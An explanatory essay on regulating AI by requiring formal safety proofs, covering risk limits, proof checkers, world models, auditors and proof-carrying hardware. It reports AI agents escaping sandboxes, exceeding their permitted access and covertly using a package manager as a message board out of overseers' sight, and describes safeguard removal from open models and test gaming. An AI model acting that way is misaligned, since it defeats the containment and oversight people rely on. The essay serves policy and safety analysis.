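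The target itself is harder to defend. In Gilman's *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, Russell puts the death toll at Chernobyl at around 4,000. Extinction would kill about two million times as many people, yet his target for it is only 10 to 100 times stricter than for a meltdown. If the acceptable chance fell in proportion to the deaths, it would be about one in 20 trillion. The nuclear starting point is also uncertain. American reactor designers only have to show that core damage is expected less than once in 10,000 years, a limit a thousand times looser than the one Russell cites, though core damage need not release much radiation. A legislature would have to choose a number by political judgement, because the nuclear comparison doesn't determine one.

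NDTV reported a more workable version of Russell's idea, in which governments set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence.

### Affirmative safety and "Taking control"

The policy paper *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that regulators choose categories of risk and set a limit for each, and that developers of high-risk AI show that they stay below the limits. Its example limits are one in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons and for widespread loss of control, one in 10,000 for misinformation that threatens democratic institutions, and one in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock.

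The examples don't specify whether a limit applies per year, per model or per company. If it applies to each company each year, ten companies that stay exactly at one in 100,000 for fifty years create a total risk of about 0.5%. If it covers everything a company will ever do, the total is 0.01%. Experts have misread such limits. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025) presents the American nuclear regulator's 0.1% figure as a cap on the chance that a reactor increases cancer risk among people living nearby. Wasil and colleagues explain that it means 0.1% of certain other risks that people already face.

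Under "Affirmative safety", a developer could show that it meets the limits with behavioural evidence from a model's outputs, cognitive evidence from its internal workings, and developmental evidence from how it was built. Regulators could also ask about information security, safety culture and plans for emergencies. They could require the developer to find a statement about the model's internals that would be evidence of safety if true, and then formally prove it. They could also require developers to verify formally that a powerful system stays safe within provable limits on its capability.

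A proof is therefore one of several things regulators could demand under this scheme. Wasil and colleagues knew of few formal guarantees for frontier systems when they wrote. They suggest that if researchers discover a way to build powerful systems that are safe by design, governments may have to require that method for models above some level of capability, because it might cost more than the alternatives. Such a proof requirement would start only once someone could meet it. It would avoid banning systems for lack of a technique that nobody has, but it would also give companies little reason to look for the technique, since finding it would trigger the requirement.

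"Taking control", which Andrea Miotti first published with Akash Wasil in 2023, has an earlier deadline and a stricter limit. Nobody outside a single international research institution could train a model with more than $10^{24}$ calculations, about the size of the original ChatGPT by Miotti's estimate. Above a lower danger threshold, a company would have to convince regulators that the risk of extinction is acceptably low, both before building a system and before deploying it. Systems below that threshold would be unaffected. Miotti proposes that Britain develop "Safety Proofs" based on a minimal list of properties that developers should demonstrate.

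The word "proofs" is loose here. Miotti's possible criteria include evidence that a company understands how its system reaches conclusions, a convincing case that the system can't deceive people on its own, and evidence that getting round its safeguards would cost more than, say, $100,000. Most of this evidence would come from experiments and expert argument. He admits that AI experts don't know how to show that a system is safe in this sense, so at first the rule would work much like a ban within his middle tier.

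### Why a law would ask for a proof and not test results

A clean record in $n$ independent tests caps the likely failure rate $p$. The chance of such a record is $(1-p)^n$, and at 95% confidence the cap is the $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

To show that a system causes a catastrophe less than once in 100 million years, Russell's looser target, a developer would need about 300 million years of operation without a catastrophe, by the statistical rule of three. A million copies running at once would still take 300 years. In theory, 300 million copies could do it in one year, but copies of one model share the same flaws and might all fail on the same trigger, so they aren't independent trials. A failure that caused human extinction would also leave no one to record it.

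Testing is much more practical when the limit is looser. By the rule of three, a limit of one failure in 1,000 takes 3,000 trials without a failure, and one in 100,000 takes 300,000. A developer could run that many quickly if each trial is a single answer and a failure in the test harms nobody. Test results can then be enough if the test inputs resemble real use. The case for proof is strongest where the limit is extremely low or where somebody is searching for inputs that cause a failure.

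The board game Go gives an example of the second problem. Russell told the Senate that some Go programs were rated more than 1,000 points above the best human player. His research group showed that an average player could beat them with an unusual but legal style of play that would give a human opponent no trouble. The programs' usual opponents hadn't played that way, so more games against those opponents would have made the programs' record longer without revealing the weakness.

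Tegmark and Omohundro add that an adversary can easily manufacture or manipulate evidence, so only a proof deserves complete trust. Companies can manipulate evidence too. A reader responding to Marcus, in *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI*, pointed out that if regulators fix a test in advance, companies will train models to recognise it, as Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise emissions tests. If regulators keep the test secret and change it often, nobody can hold the regulators to account. A proof requirement largely avoids this problem because a regulator can publish the exact specification years ahead, and a developer can pass only by proving that its system meets it. Developers can still exploit whatever the specification fails to forbid.

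But the rule of three also applies to a proof's assumptions. If the only evidence for a world model is 10,000 experiments without an error, the model could still be wrong in about three of every 10,000 cases. To claim a real-world risk of one in 100 million, a developer needs that much confidence in the assumptions too, and tests alone can't provide it.

A proof can let a developer combine smaller pieces of evidence. Suppose an AI agent can cause a disaster only by getting past two barriers, and each barrier fails at most once in 10,000 attempts. If the failures are independent, both barriers fail together at most once in 100 million attempts. Testing each barrier separately takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, or 60,000 in total, instead of the 300 million needed to test both together. Engineers use the same reasoning to estimate the risk of reactor accidents and aircraft disasters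 that are too rare to test for directly. The weak point is the assumption of independence. The agents that escaped OpenAI's isolated environment in July 2026 did so by chaining vulnerabilities together. A proof that an agent cannot bypass the barriers, and that no single fault disables both, would make the calculation much more believable.

### The argument from Gödel's completeness theorem

Tegmark and Omohundro call their approach the only path to controllable AGI partly because they hold that a computer must have a flaw if no proof of its safety exists. This claim rests on Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem, which is distinct from his better-known incompleteness theorems. The completeness theorem applies to first-order logic, the standard logic of mathematics, and states that if a statement is true in every structure that satisfies a set of axioms, it can be proved from those axioms. So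 if a statement has no proof, some structure satisfies the axioms but violates the statement.

A pair of traffic lights shows why the claim holds for a finite machine. Each light is red or green, so there are four possible states. Both lights start red, and the controller can turn either one green but must turn it red again before doing anything else. From red-red, the machine can move to red-green or green-red, and from either of those it can only return to red-red. The list of these three states and the moves between them is a proof that both lights are never green at once. If the controller could turn the second light green while the first was still green, no such proof would exist, and the sequence of moves leading to green-green would be the violation. A finite machine always has either a proof or a violation, and with so few states you can check them all to find out which, so Gödel's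 incompleteness theorems are not an obstacle.

A legislature can't infer as much from this as the word "only" suggests. The theorem is about a description of the machine, so if a relay sticks and shows green when the controller has ordered red, cars can collide even though the proof is valid. Tegmark and Omohundro list as an open research problem how to bound the errors that arise when engineers treat a physical device as a computation. The claim "nobody will be harmed" is even harder to prove, because the proof would need axioms about people, diseases and economies, and nobody has a complete set of those.

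A proof may also be too long for anyone to write down, and a violation may exist that no adversary will ever find. For example, the claim "only the owner can produce a valid signature" is false for a digital signature protected by a 256-bit secret key, because a stranger might guess the key. The chance is about one in $10^{77}$ per guess, so banks rely on such signatures, as does the hardware that Tegmark and Omohundro propose.

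A law should accept sound bounds on the probability of a violation as well as absolute proofs, because a ban on any chance of violation would outlaw ordinary cryptography.

### What laws and commitments require now

Neither the European Union nor any of the American measures described here requires a developer to supply a formal proof. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than $10^{25}$ calculations. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents, but doesn't have to wait for approval before releasing it.

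California came closer to a rule about outcomes. Its bill SB 1047 covered models whose training took more than $10^{26}$ calculations and cost more than $100 million, and it concerned "critical harms" such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. An earlier draft required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risks of such harm, which it described as less than full or practical certainty. That draft would have accepted tests and expert judgement. In August 2024 legislators weakened the phrase to "reasonable care". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the next month, partly because it did not cover smaller models that might be just as dangerous.

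Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, in 2025. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model, and report critical safety incidents to the state. Each developer decides what level of risk is acceptable. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than a day's revenue for the companies with the heaviest duties, those with revenue above $500 million a year. New York's legislators passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, which would have prohibited the release of a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended law, which takes effect in January 2027, follows California's emphasis on published frameworks and incident reports.

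The White House accord of September 2026 is legally weaker than either. The Associated Press described it as voluntary in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The companies that signed it promised internal controls and an outside auditor, but nobody can enforce those promises in court.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a plan that would eventually require AI models to pass an assessment before deployment. Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has argued since 2023 for mandatory testing before release, quotes the plan. Companies would at first volunteer their models for review by a standards body up to 30 days before release. Once the assessment was shown to be reliable, a model would have to pass it before a company could deploy it in the United States. This requirement has the same legal structure as a proof requirement,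 because no system could be released until it passed, but it calls for an assessment instead of a proof. A legislature could adopt such a rule now and add a proof of particular properties to the assessment later.

The American government has already suspended a model without any such standard. According to Gilman, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model and the private version, Mythos 5, three days after release because they could carry out cyberattacks, and lifted the restrictions a couple of weeks later. Russell told him that the White House had begun talking to the leading companies about a regime like the FDA's, though this is Russell's account of private discussions. A written requirement would at least let a company know beforehand what could get its model suspended and what it would have to show to get it released again.

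In September 2026 Russell supported Amodei's call for limits on AI but objected to describing it as a slowdown. In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he compared the right rule to a barrier across a racetrack, which developers may pass only once they have shown that their system has the necessary safety properties. Lawmakers could require proofs for the few properties that engineers can state exactly, such as which computers a system can reach, and impose a duty of reasonable care for everything else. Regulators can check a proof before anyone is hurt, whereas courts mostly apply a duty of care after harm has happened.

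## Who would approve the specifications, world models and checkers

A regulator can check a proof by running a program, but people must first decide which checker to trust, which world model describes the system's surroundings well enough, and which specification to impose. If any of these choices is wrong, a dangerous system can be certified. The checker is the easiest to approve because its task is purely mathematical.

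### Qualifying the checker

Most proof languages, like Lean, leave the checking to a small kernel, so faults in the rest of the software shouldn't matter and an authority can concentrate on the kernel. Experts can read it line by line, try to break it and compare its results with those of other checkers. Aviation regulators already do something similar when they require a manufacturer to qualify a software tool before relying on its output without checking it. They want more evidence when an error could do more harm.

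Proof checkers can still accept false proofs, as Lean's kernel did in 2026. In July, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about whole numbers. The disproof was wrong, but it passed both Lean's kernel and Nanoda, an independent checker, as Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* recounts. According to Lean's July release notes (2026), the kernel mishandled certain nested definitions, so a malicious program could get it to accept any statement. Nanoda didn't have this flaw, but Kumar's proof also exploited a different flaw in Nanoda. Lean's developers repaired the kernel an hour after the formal report, according to a postmortem that skybrian quoted on a forum in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

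The September release notes of Lean (2026) describe the three flaws that OpenAI reported. Nanoda rejected the false proofs that exploited one of them but accepted a false proof that exploited another. The third flaw was in the software that manages the kernel's memory, and an attacker needed a machine with at least 18 gigabytes free to exploit it. Lean's developers point out that all three require deliberately constructed input, so they matter mainly to people who check proofs from untrusted sources. A regulator would be in that position, since every proof would come from a company with a lot to lose if the regulator rejected it.

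An authority also has to trust code outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean marking a nonsensical proof as checked because of a fault in a function that cuts up text. Lean's developers now require a newer version of an arithmetic library because bugs in older versions could lead to false results. A commenter on Hacker News described a researcher who attacked a program with proofs of correctness and found two bugs, neither in the proven code. One was in the underlying runtime software, and the other violated a property that nobody had specified.

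If an approved checker turns out to have a flaw, every certificate that depends on it is in doubt. An authority that has kept the proofs can run them all through the corrected checker, which is much faster than repeating a faulty drug trial. A law would therefore need to make developers deposit their complete proofs, and to settle whether a system may keep running while its proofs are rechecked. Requiring several independent checkers would also help. As Kumar's proof suggests, attackers can look for a flaw in each one, but every extra checker gives them more work.

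### Approving a world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building a world model from 0 to 5 by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; the training data and the system's design contain hidden assumptions about the world |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect |
| 2 | Models of cause and effect that a machine has learned, which people test against models from the scientific literature |
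| 3 | Models of cause and effect that human experts have audited in full |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None, because the specification holds in every possible world |

An authority could check a level 1 simulator only by testing it, so the limits of testing would apply again. At level 3, experts can read the whole model and dispute particular claims in it. Engineers already write such models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, but Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that handwritten models can be accurate enough for systems that deal with human users or the world economy. For those systems, machine learning would have to produce the model, and experts would audit it.

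People are the hardest part to model. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a readable and highly accurate model of human behaviour would amount to AGI. They propose instead that the model list a set of things a person might do, and that the verifier prove the system safe for all of them. A model for a self-driving car could allow for a pedestrian moving in any direction at up to running speed. The proof then doesn't depend on predicting pedestrians, though the car may have to pass them very slowly. The method is much less useful for a chatbot, because hardly any answer is provably harmless if users might do anything with it. The authority would have to decide which reactions to leave out, and it couldn't make that decision mathematically.

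Approval also has to take account of how long and how widely the system will run, because the assurance that a proof supports, $(1-\epsilon)^n$, shrinks with every step. Even if the chance $\epsilon$ that the world model is wrong at each step is only one in a million, the assurance after a million steps is

$$(1-10^{-6})^{10^6} \approx e^{-1} \approx 37\%.$$

A system that takes one step a second reaches a million steps in less than twelve days, and a thousand copies together reach that total in 17 minutes. To keep the assurance at 99% over a million steps, the error probability per step, $\epsilon$, would have to be about one in 100 million. By the rule of three, supporting that figure would take about 300 million observed steps without an error.

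The 37% is a lower bound on the chance that the system stays safe. The true chance may be far higher, because most errors in a world model are harmless. An authority could raise the figure by requiring a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens. If the monitor stops the system in time after 999 of every 1,000 errors, the assurance after a million steps goes back up to 99.9%. This works for a program that can stop at any moment, but not for an aircraft's controller.

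### Approving a specification

Dalrymple and colleagues have a separate scale for specifications, from 0 to 7.

| Level | Specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | The intuitions and preferences of human judges |
| 2 | Ordinary language that an opaque AI system interprets |
| 3 | Handwritten formal rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to state |
| 4 | Formal logic in which neural networks define some of the human concepts |
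| 5 | Formal parts that AI systems write and people audit |
| 6 | Handwritten formal rules for safety in general |
| 7 | A formal account of everything people might want, in every context |

Level 3 is about as far as an authority could go now. At level 4, a rule might forbid a robot to touch an injured person but rely on a neural network to recognise injured people. The proof would still be valid if the network missed someone, so the authority would have to test the network as well as read the rule. At level 5, people have to audit all the text the AI systems write.

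Dalrymple and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm can depend on almost any fact about the person who follows it, so the rule would need an extremely detailed world model. A rule against advice that the system believes to be harmful avoids this problem, but it would require a reliable way to read the system's beliefs. People also disagree about which borderline cases count as harm.

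Dalrymple and colleagues want collective deliberation to set the limits on risk in the specification, but they don't say who should deliberate or how. The limits could be expressed as a risk curve, an established format that sets the highest acceptable frequency for accidents of each size. Dutch planners have used one for chemical plants, under which accidents that kill ten or more people should happen at a plant less than once in 100,000 years, and those that kill a hundred or more less than once in ten million years. A parliament can debate numbers like these, but a technical body would have to translate them into formal logic, because a parliament can't easily tell whether ten pages of logic express them correctly. That body could publish examples of behaviour that the formula allows and forbids, so that people who can't read the formula can still object to its effects.

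### A rule about network addresses

A rule that a program may contact only the network addresses on a list $L$ is easy to approve, because anyone can read the list and every term has an exact meaning. The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 is a useful test of such a rule, because OpenAI's agents got round controls that the company had designed to keep them off the internet (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026).

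No sensible list for that exercise would have included Hugging Face, so the attack would have broken the rule as most people would understand it. But according to Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*, the agents reached the internet by manipulating a package manager, a server that supplies programs with software components. The list would presumably have included that server, so a proof that the agents' own program contacts only listed addresses could have remained valid throughout the attack.

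A better rule would cover chains of machines. Let $R$ be the set of all addresses that the agents can cause any machine to contact, directly or through others. The rule is then

$$R \subseteq L.$$

This rule is as easy to state as the original and would have covered the attack. Proving it is much harder, because engineers would have to show that the package server never passes on a forbidden request, whatever the agents send it. If they couldn't, OpenAI would have had to disconnect the server from the internet or go without a certificate.

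Even this rule wouldn't have stopped the agents from communicating through the package manager, which Engadget reports they used as a message board. OpenAI noticed the activity in May and closed off the access, but the agents kept exploiting vulnerabilities to reach the internet through June. Preventing the message board would take a separate rule about which agents may share storage. That rule is also simple, but someone has to think of it before agents find a way to communicate through shared storage.

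In September another OpenAI agent found a gap in its isolated environment and sent at least 20 queries to an outside chatbot. Doan reports in *Another OpenAI sandbox fails, agentic AI system gains internet access* that a human reviewer acknowledged the alarm within three minutes, but that more than two hours passed before anyone stopped the training run. A gatekeeper that provably blocks unlisted addresses would have stopped the first query, as long as the agent could not bypass it.

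### A DNA synthesiser that must prove its product safe

Tegmark and Omohundro proposed a far more ambitious specification. A DNA synthesiser, a machine that builds DNA to order, would have to formally verify that each product was safe for humans. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says this would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Biologists don't know what all the DNA in the human body does, and he says about 40% of RNA is not understood. Researchers recently found RNA in the gut that assembles itself into rectangles, and they have little idea what it does. The proof would also need quantum chemistry far beyond what anyone can do today.

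He objects to the whole framework of specification, world model and verifier on similar grounds. He thinks it only moves the problem, because the developer still has to convince everyone that the world model matches the world. He would rather people work directly on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't happen.

One reply is that every method rests on assumptions, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Dalrymple and colleagues add that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee by the right amount. They also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, the world must be predictable enough for somebody to model it accurately.

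Their reply is a strong defence of writing assumptions down, but it doesn't make the DNA proposal workable. Somebody who wants to cause harm needs to find only one sequence that works, perhaps by copying a known virus. The synthesiser would need proof that every sequence it accepts is harmless, including sequences that no organism has ever carried. An AI system could be good enough at biology for the first task but nowhere near good enough for the second. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect model of physics couldn't establish whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells. If a model of DNA accurately represented its uncertainty, the synthesiser would probably have to refuse most unfamiliar orders.

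An authority could approve a narrower rule that requires the machine to refuse any sequence resembling one on a list of dangerous sequences. Many DNA suppliers already screen orders this way. A proof would add assurance that the machine screens every order, even if an employee or a hacker tries to switch the screening off, but it wouldn't show that the list is complete. Experts would have to compile the list using the kind of threat modelling that Hatfield-Dodds recommends, so his approach can be combined with a modest proof requirement.

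### Bodies that could do the approving

Omohundro has suggested that a body such as NIST, the American government's standards institute, could publish shared specifications. NIST already does this for cryptography. It chose AES, now the standard cipher, in an open competition in which researchers attacked the candidates for more than two years. But in 2006 it published a random-number generator that cryptographers soon suspected of containing a back door for the National Security Agency, and it didn't drop the generator until 2014. A government institute is well suited to publishing shared specifications if outsiders can attack the drafts and it acts on what they find.

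Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed regulatory markets, in which the government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators that compete to find the best way of achieving them. Every AI company has to hire one, and the government can withdraw a regulator's licence if the results are poor. Private regulators could pay enough to attract specialists, and could revise a world model faster than a government agency can. But catastrophes are too rare to show which regulators are doing badly. Suppose the government tolerates one catastrophe in 10,000 years among each regulator's clients. A regulator so lenient that the rate is a hundred times higher would still have about a 60% chance of getting through fifty years without a catastrophe.

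California adopted a weaker, related approach on 9 September 2026, when Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 (text and earlier drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813*, 2026) lets a state agency designate "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. From 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who carries out a covered AI audit to register with the state. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that registered auditors may not review their own earlier work and must keep their reports for at least ten years. Companies do not have to hire an auditor to develop or deploy AI.

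The legislature removed most of what would have made SB 813 a model for a proof requirement. *SB 813* (2026), a July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a version in which a state commission would have written minimum standards for complying with the law and advanced standards for safety beyond that. Under the final text, California will approve auditors, but nobody will approve a specification. The agency considers existing standards when it chooses auditors, and each applicant proposes its own metrics and methods. The audits cover a company's internal controls, processes and systems.

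The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, still opposed both bills because it feared California would create a separate regime while national and international standards were being developed, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported them. Nine days after signing the bills, Newsom ordered the agency to publish its criteria for these organisations by May 2027, and asked for expert advice on placing their staff inside frontier AI companies.

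In the European Union, member states designate "notified bodies", mostly private companies, to assess certain products before sale. Under the AI Act, these bodies will assess some high-risk systems, such as AI in many medical devices, while developers of most other high-risk systems may assess their own. Developers who follow official European standards are presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the law, so the committees that write the standards decide much of what counts as compliance. A proof requirement could work the same way, with committees writing the specifications and notified bodies judging whether a world model fits a particular product.

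### Lenient verifiers and scarce experts

Companies that can choose their own verifier will tend to choose a lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate their mortgage securities and could choose whichever agency gave the best rating. SB 813 forbids auditors to accept payment that depends on the result of an assessment, but a client who dislikes the result can still hire another auditor the next year.

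A proof requirement removes part of this problem, because the proof can come from anyone, including the company's own engineers. A lenient verifier could still help a client by approving a world model that leaves out difficult cases. The authority could prevent this by publishing one world model for each type of product, or by assigning reviewers itself and paying them from a levy on the industry. Under a proposal by Anthropic, quoted in the Assembly committee's analysis, independent evaluators would publish their reviews of a developer's risk report and say where they disagree with it, so that other experts could notice a reviewer who never objects.

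It may be harder to find enough reviewers. Few people can read formal logic, and fewer still also know enough virology or network security to notice what a world model omits. Most who do can earn more at the companies they would be reviewing. AB 1405 bars an auditor from assigning anyone who, within the previous twelve months, was materially responsible at the client for the subject of the audit. This rule is sensible but makes the pool smaller. In 2023 the EU postponed deadlines under its new medical device rules, partly because there were too few notified bodies to assess every product in time. An authority for AI would do better to begin with a few properties that many products share, so that a small group of experts could approve one specification for hundreds of systems.

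### Approval after an update

When a developer changes a system, the system needs a new proof. If its purpose and surroundings are the same, the authority can reuse the specification and world model, and re-approval takes only a run of the checker. Older schemes are much slower. Each NIST certificate for cryptographic software covers one exact version, so a company that repairs a security flaw may have to wait for a new certificate. Until then, its government customers must choose between the certified version with the known flaw and the repaired version without a certificate.

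Changes to what a system can do or how it is used are harder to handle. A customer-service model that gains access to a payment system can do things that its world model doesn't cover. The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but exempts changes that the developer planned and the assessors reviewed in advance. An authority could similarly approve a range of tools and settings at the start, and the proof would have to cover that range.

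A world model can also become wrong when the AI system stays the same. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of drivers who behave more aggressively around self-driving cars once they are used to them, so that the cars' presence changes the conditions under which they were shown to be safe. Approvals of world models should therefore expire, or lapse when a monitor finds too many wrong predictions. If many products share one model, all their certificates would lapse together, and an authority would need a plan for hospitals or banks that suddenly had to switch off a system.

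### When a proved system does harm

If a system with a full proof of safety injures someone, one of the proof's assumptions, such as the accuracy of the world model, must have been false. Investigators can rerun the proof and compare the model with the record of events. This probably makes the cause easier to find than after an ordinary software failure, but they still have to decide who should pay.

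As first drafted, SB 813 would have made certification an affirmative defence, so a developer could defeat a claim for injury or property damage by showing that its system was certified at the time. Legislators then reduced this to a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which meant an injured person could still win by proving otherwise. The signed law includes neither provision. Under it, an audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit, and courts will have to decide how much weight it carries.

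Whether certification protects the developer from liability matters more if the government writes the specification. Governments are often immune from lawsuits over policy decisions, so with complete protection for the developer, people harmed through a gap in the official specification might have nobody to sue. It would be fairer to keep the developer liable for harms the specification doesn't cover and for errors in any world model it supplied.

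Certifiers may also be held liable for their mistakes. A French company called PIP sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone while TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, was certifying its quality system. The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that notified bodies have no general duty to examine the devices themselves, though they must act on evidence that something is wrong. French courts later held TÜV Rheinland liable to some of the women who had received the implants. California's covered audits also examine a company's procedures rather than its product, so an auditor could approve the procedures of a company whose AI system is dangerous.

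## The proposal for hardware that runs only proven code

A law that requires proof of safety before deployment works on companies because a government can fine them or take their products off the market. It works much less well on open-weight models. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone can then run or retrain a copy, and no regulator can recall the file. The barrier Russell described to NDTV, which developers could pass only by demonstrating safety, would come too late for a model that is already public.

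Tegmark and Omohundro gave two examples in 2023. Meta let academic researchers use a powerful language model, and within a week somebody had leaked the weights, which spread over a file-sharing network. An anonymous hacker turned another open model into "Chaos-GPT" and gave it the goal of destroying humanity, though it wasn't capable enough to do any harm. In an October 2023 podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Steve Omohundro on Provably Safe AGI*, Omohundro recalled that somebody had stripped the safeguards from one of Meta's open models in a day for $800. Users can still remove safeguards from open-weight models in 2026, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

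Russell made the same argument in November 2026 in ERR's *TI pioneer*, an interview with Estonia's public broadcaster. He warned that within a year open-weight models could be so capable that publishing them would be like handing weapons to billions of people. He wants manufacturers to build an unremovable safety lock into chips, because nobody can stop software from spreading, and a cryptographic stop code that a misbehaving AI agent couldn't crack, disable or delete by copying itself. ERR's summary calls the lock the only solution, while Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026) calls it a possible safeguard. Three years earlier, Tegmark and Omohundro had outlined a hardware lock that lets code run only if it comes with a proof.

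### The four parts of the 2023 design

The design starts with proof-carrying code. This code would run on provably compliant hardware, which acts only when a formal specification is met. Tegmark and Omohundro's examples are a lock that opens only for the correct key, an aircraft that will not fly into buildings, and a graphics processor (GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI) that will not run code without a proof.

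The hardware contains a provable contract, a small secure device that holds a rule and blocks an action until somebody supplies evidence that the action obeys the rule. The evidence might be a proof, a digital signature or both. The idea extends smart contracts from cryptocurrency to physical machines such as drones and chemical equipment. A provable meta-contract sets rules for other contracts. It might specify the vote required to change a contract, or require every contract to obey local law.

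They propose making all this compulsory in one sentence of their paper. Every provider of "sufficiently powerful hardware" would have to ensure that its hardware refuses any code without a proof of compliance with the agreed safety standards. They argue that breaking the rules would then be physically impossible. They would protect nuclear weapons and biological laboratories first, then GPUs and the factories that make them.

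They don't say how powerful "sufficiently powerful" is, and whether the proposal solves the problem that motivated it depends on that threshold. Training a frontier model takes a data centre, but running a model takes far less computing power. Omohundro said in 2023 that he could run language models on his Mac at about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, and he added in his 2025 essay that small models distilled from large ones are harder for governments to regulate. If the threshold covers only data-centre chips, people can still run altered small models at home. Extending it to laptops would mean putting the restricted hardware in nearly every computer in the world.

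### One program at a data-centre processor

Suppose a company wants to run a customer-service program on a processor in a data centre. The current rules, version 7, allow a program to write only to its own memory and to contact only the network addresses on a list $L_7$. A check could go as follows.

1. The company sends the program together with a proof that it meets version 7.
2. The processor computes the program's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one digit of the program. It then loads version 7 from protected storage and confirms the rule-makers' signatures.
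3. The proof checker goes through the proof step by step. It also confirms that the last line is the right claim about the program with that fingerprint, since a valid proof about some other program is worthless here.
4. If everything passes, the processor runs the program and records its fingerprint and the version number. Otherwise it refuses, and the company can correct the program or the proof and try again.
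5. The next time the company runs the same program, the processor only has to find the fingerprint in its records. This is Tegmark and Omohundro's answer to the worry that checking proofs would slow computers down.
6. The rule-makers issue version 8. A meta-contract in the processor confirms that enough of them have signed it and that it respects any higher rules, and then replaces version 7.

If version 8 only adds addresses to the list, nobody has to redo anything. One short proof that every program meeting version 7 also meets version 8 is enough for all of them:

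$$P \text{ meets } R_7 \quad\text{and}\quad R_7 \Rightarrow R_8, \qquad\text{so}\qquad P \text{ meets } R_8.$$

If version 8 removes an address, perhaps because attackers have taken it over, every recorded program needs a new proof. The rule-makers must then choose between stopping every program immediately and allowing a grace period, during which the vulnerability remains.

A processor that is disconnected from the network won't receive version 8. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest giving code a built-in expiry date, or making chips depend on a steady supply of short-lived digital tokens. A processor cut off from the rule-makers would then soon stop working. However, whoever issues the tokens can switch off every machine that needs them.

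### What the proof would be about

"Proof of compliance" could mean a proof of what the program does to the computer it runs on, which model it is, or how its outputs affect the world.

Engineers already know how to prove things about a program's memory and network use. Early proof-carrying code did this for small programs, and seL4 shows that it is possible for the core of an operating system. AI systems are easier in one respect, because the software that runs a language model is fairly small and treats the model's weights as data. An engineer can prove that this software stays within its allotted memory and contacts only approved network addresses, whatever the weights contain. Such a proof would help keep an AI agent from copying itself to another machine. But it would also hold for a model whose safeguards someone has removed, so it would not address Russell's fear that a stranger will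 ask such a model for help with a biological weapon.

Checking a model's identity is easier still, and relies more on cryptography than on proof. Omohundro (2025) suggests that cloud providers record the hash of each AI model in a signed history, which other computers can check before running the model. A processor could go further and run only models whose hashes are on an approved list. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so there is practically no chance that a chip with this lock would run an altered model.

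A matching hash shows that somebody approved the model, but not that the model is safe. The list would also exclude harmless changes until they were approved, and people have good reasons to want unapproved models. CBS News reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate the July attack because the safeguards on advanced closed models had blocked the work. That month more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. An approved list would prohibit every model that isn't on it for everybody who depends on locked chips.

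The list would have to cover ordinary programs too. If the processor accepts a general-purpose interpreter, such as Python's, a user can run an unlisted model inside it, because the processor treats the model's weights as ordinary data. The rule-makers would have to keep such tools off the chip or prove that they can't run a model, which would be hard on scientists and engineers who use the same chips for other work.

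A proof about effects, for example that a system's answers never help anyone make a pathogen, would address Russell's fear directly, but it needs a world model that connects text to what a reader might do with it. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that nobody can yet specify "Don't harm humans" formally, and they expect the early gains to come from easily stated properties, mostly in computer security. They also expect that powerful deployed systems would generally not be neural networks, which are too messy to verify.

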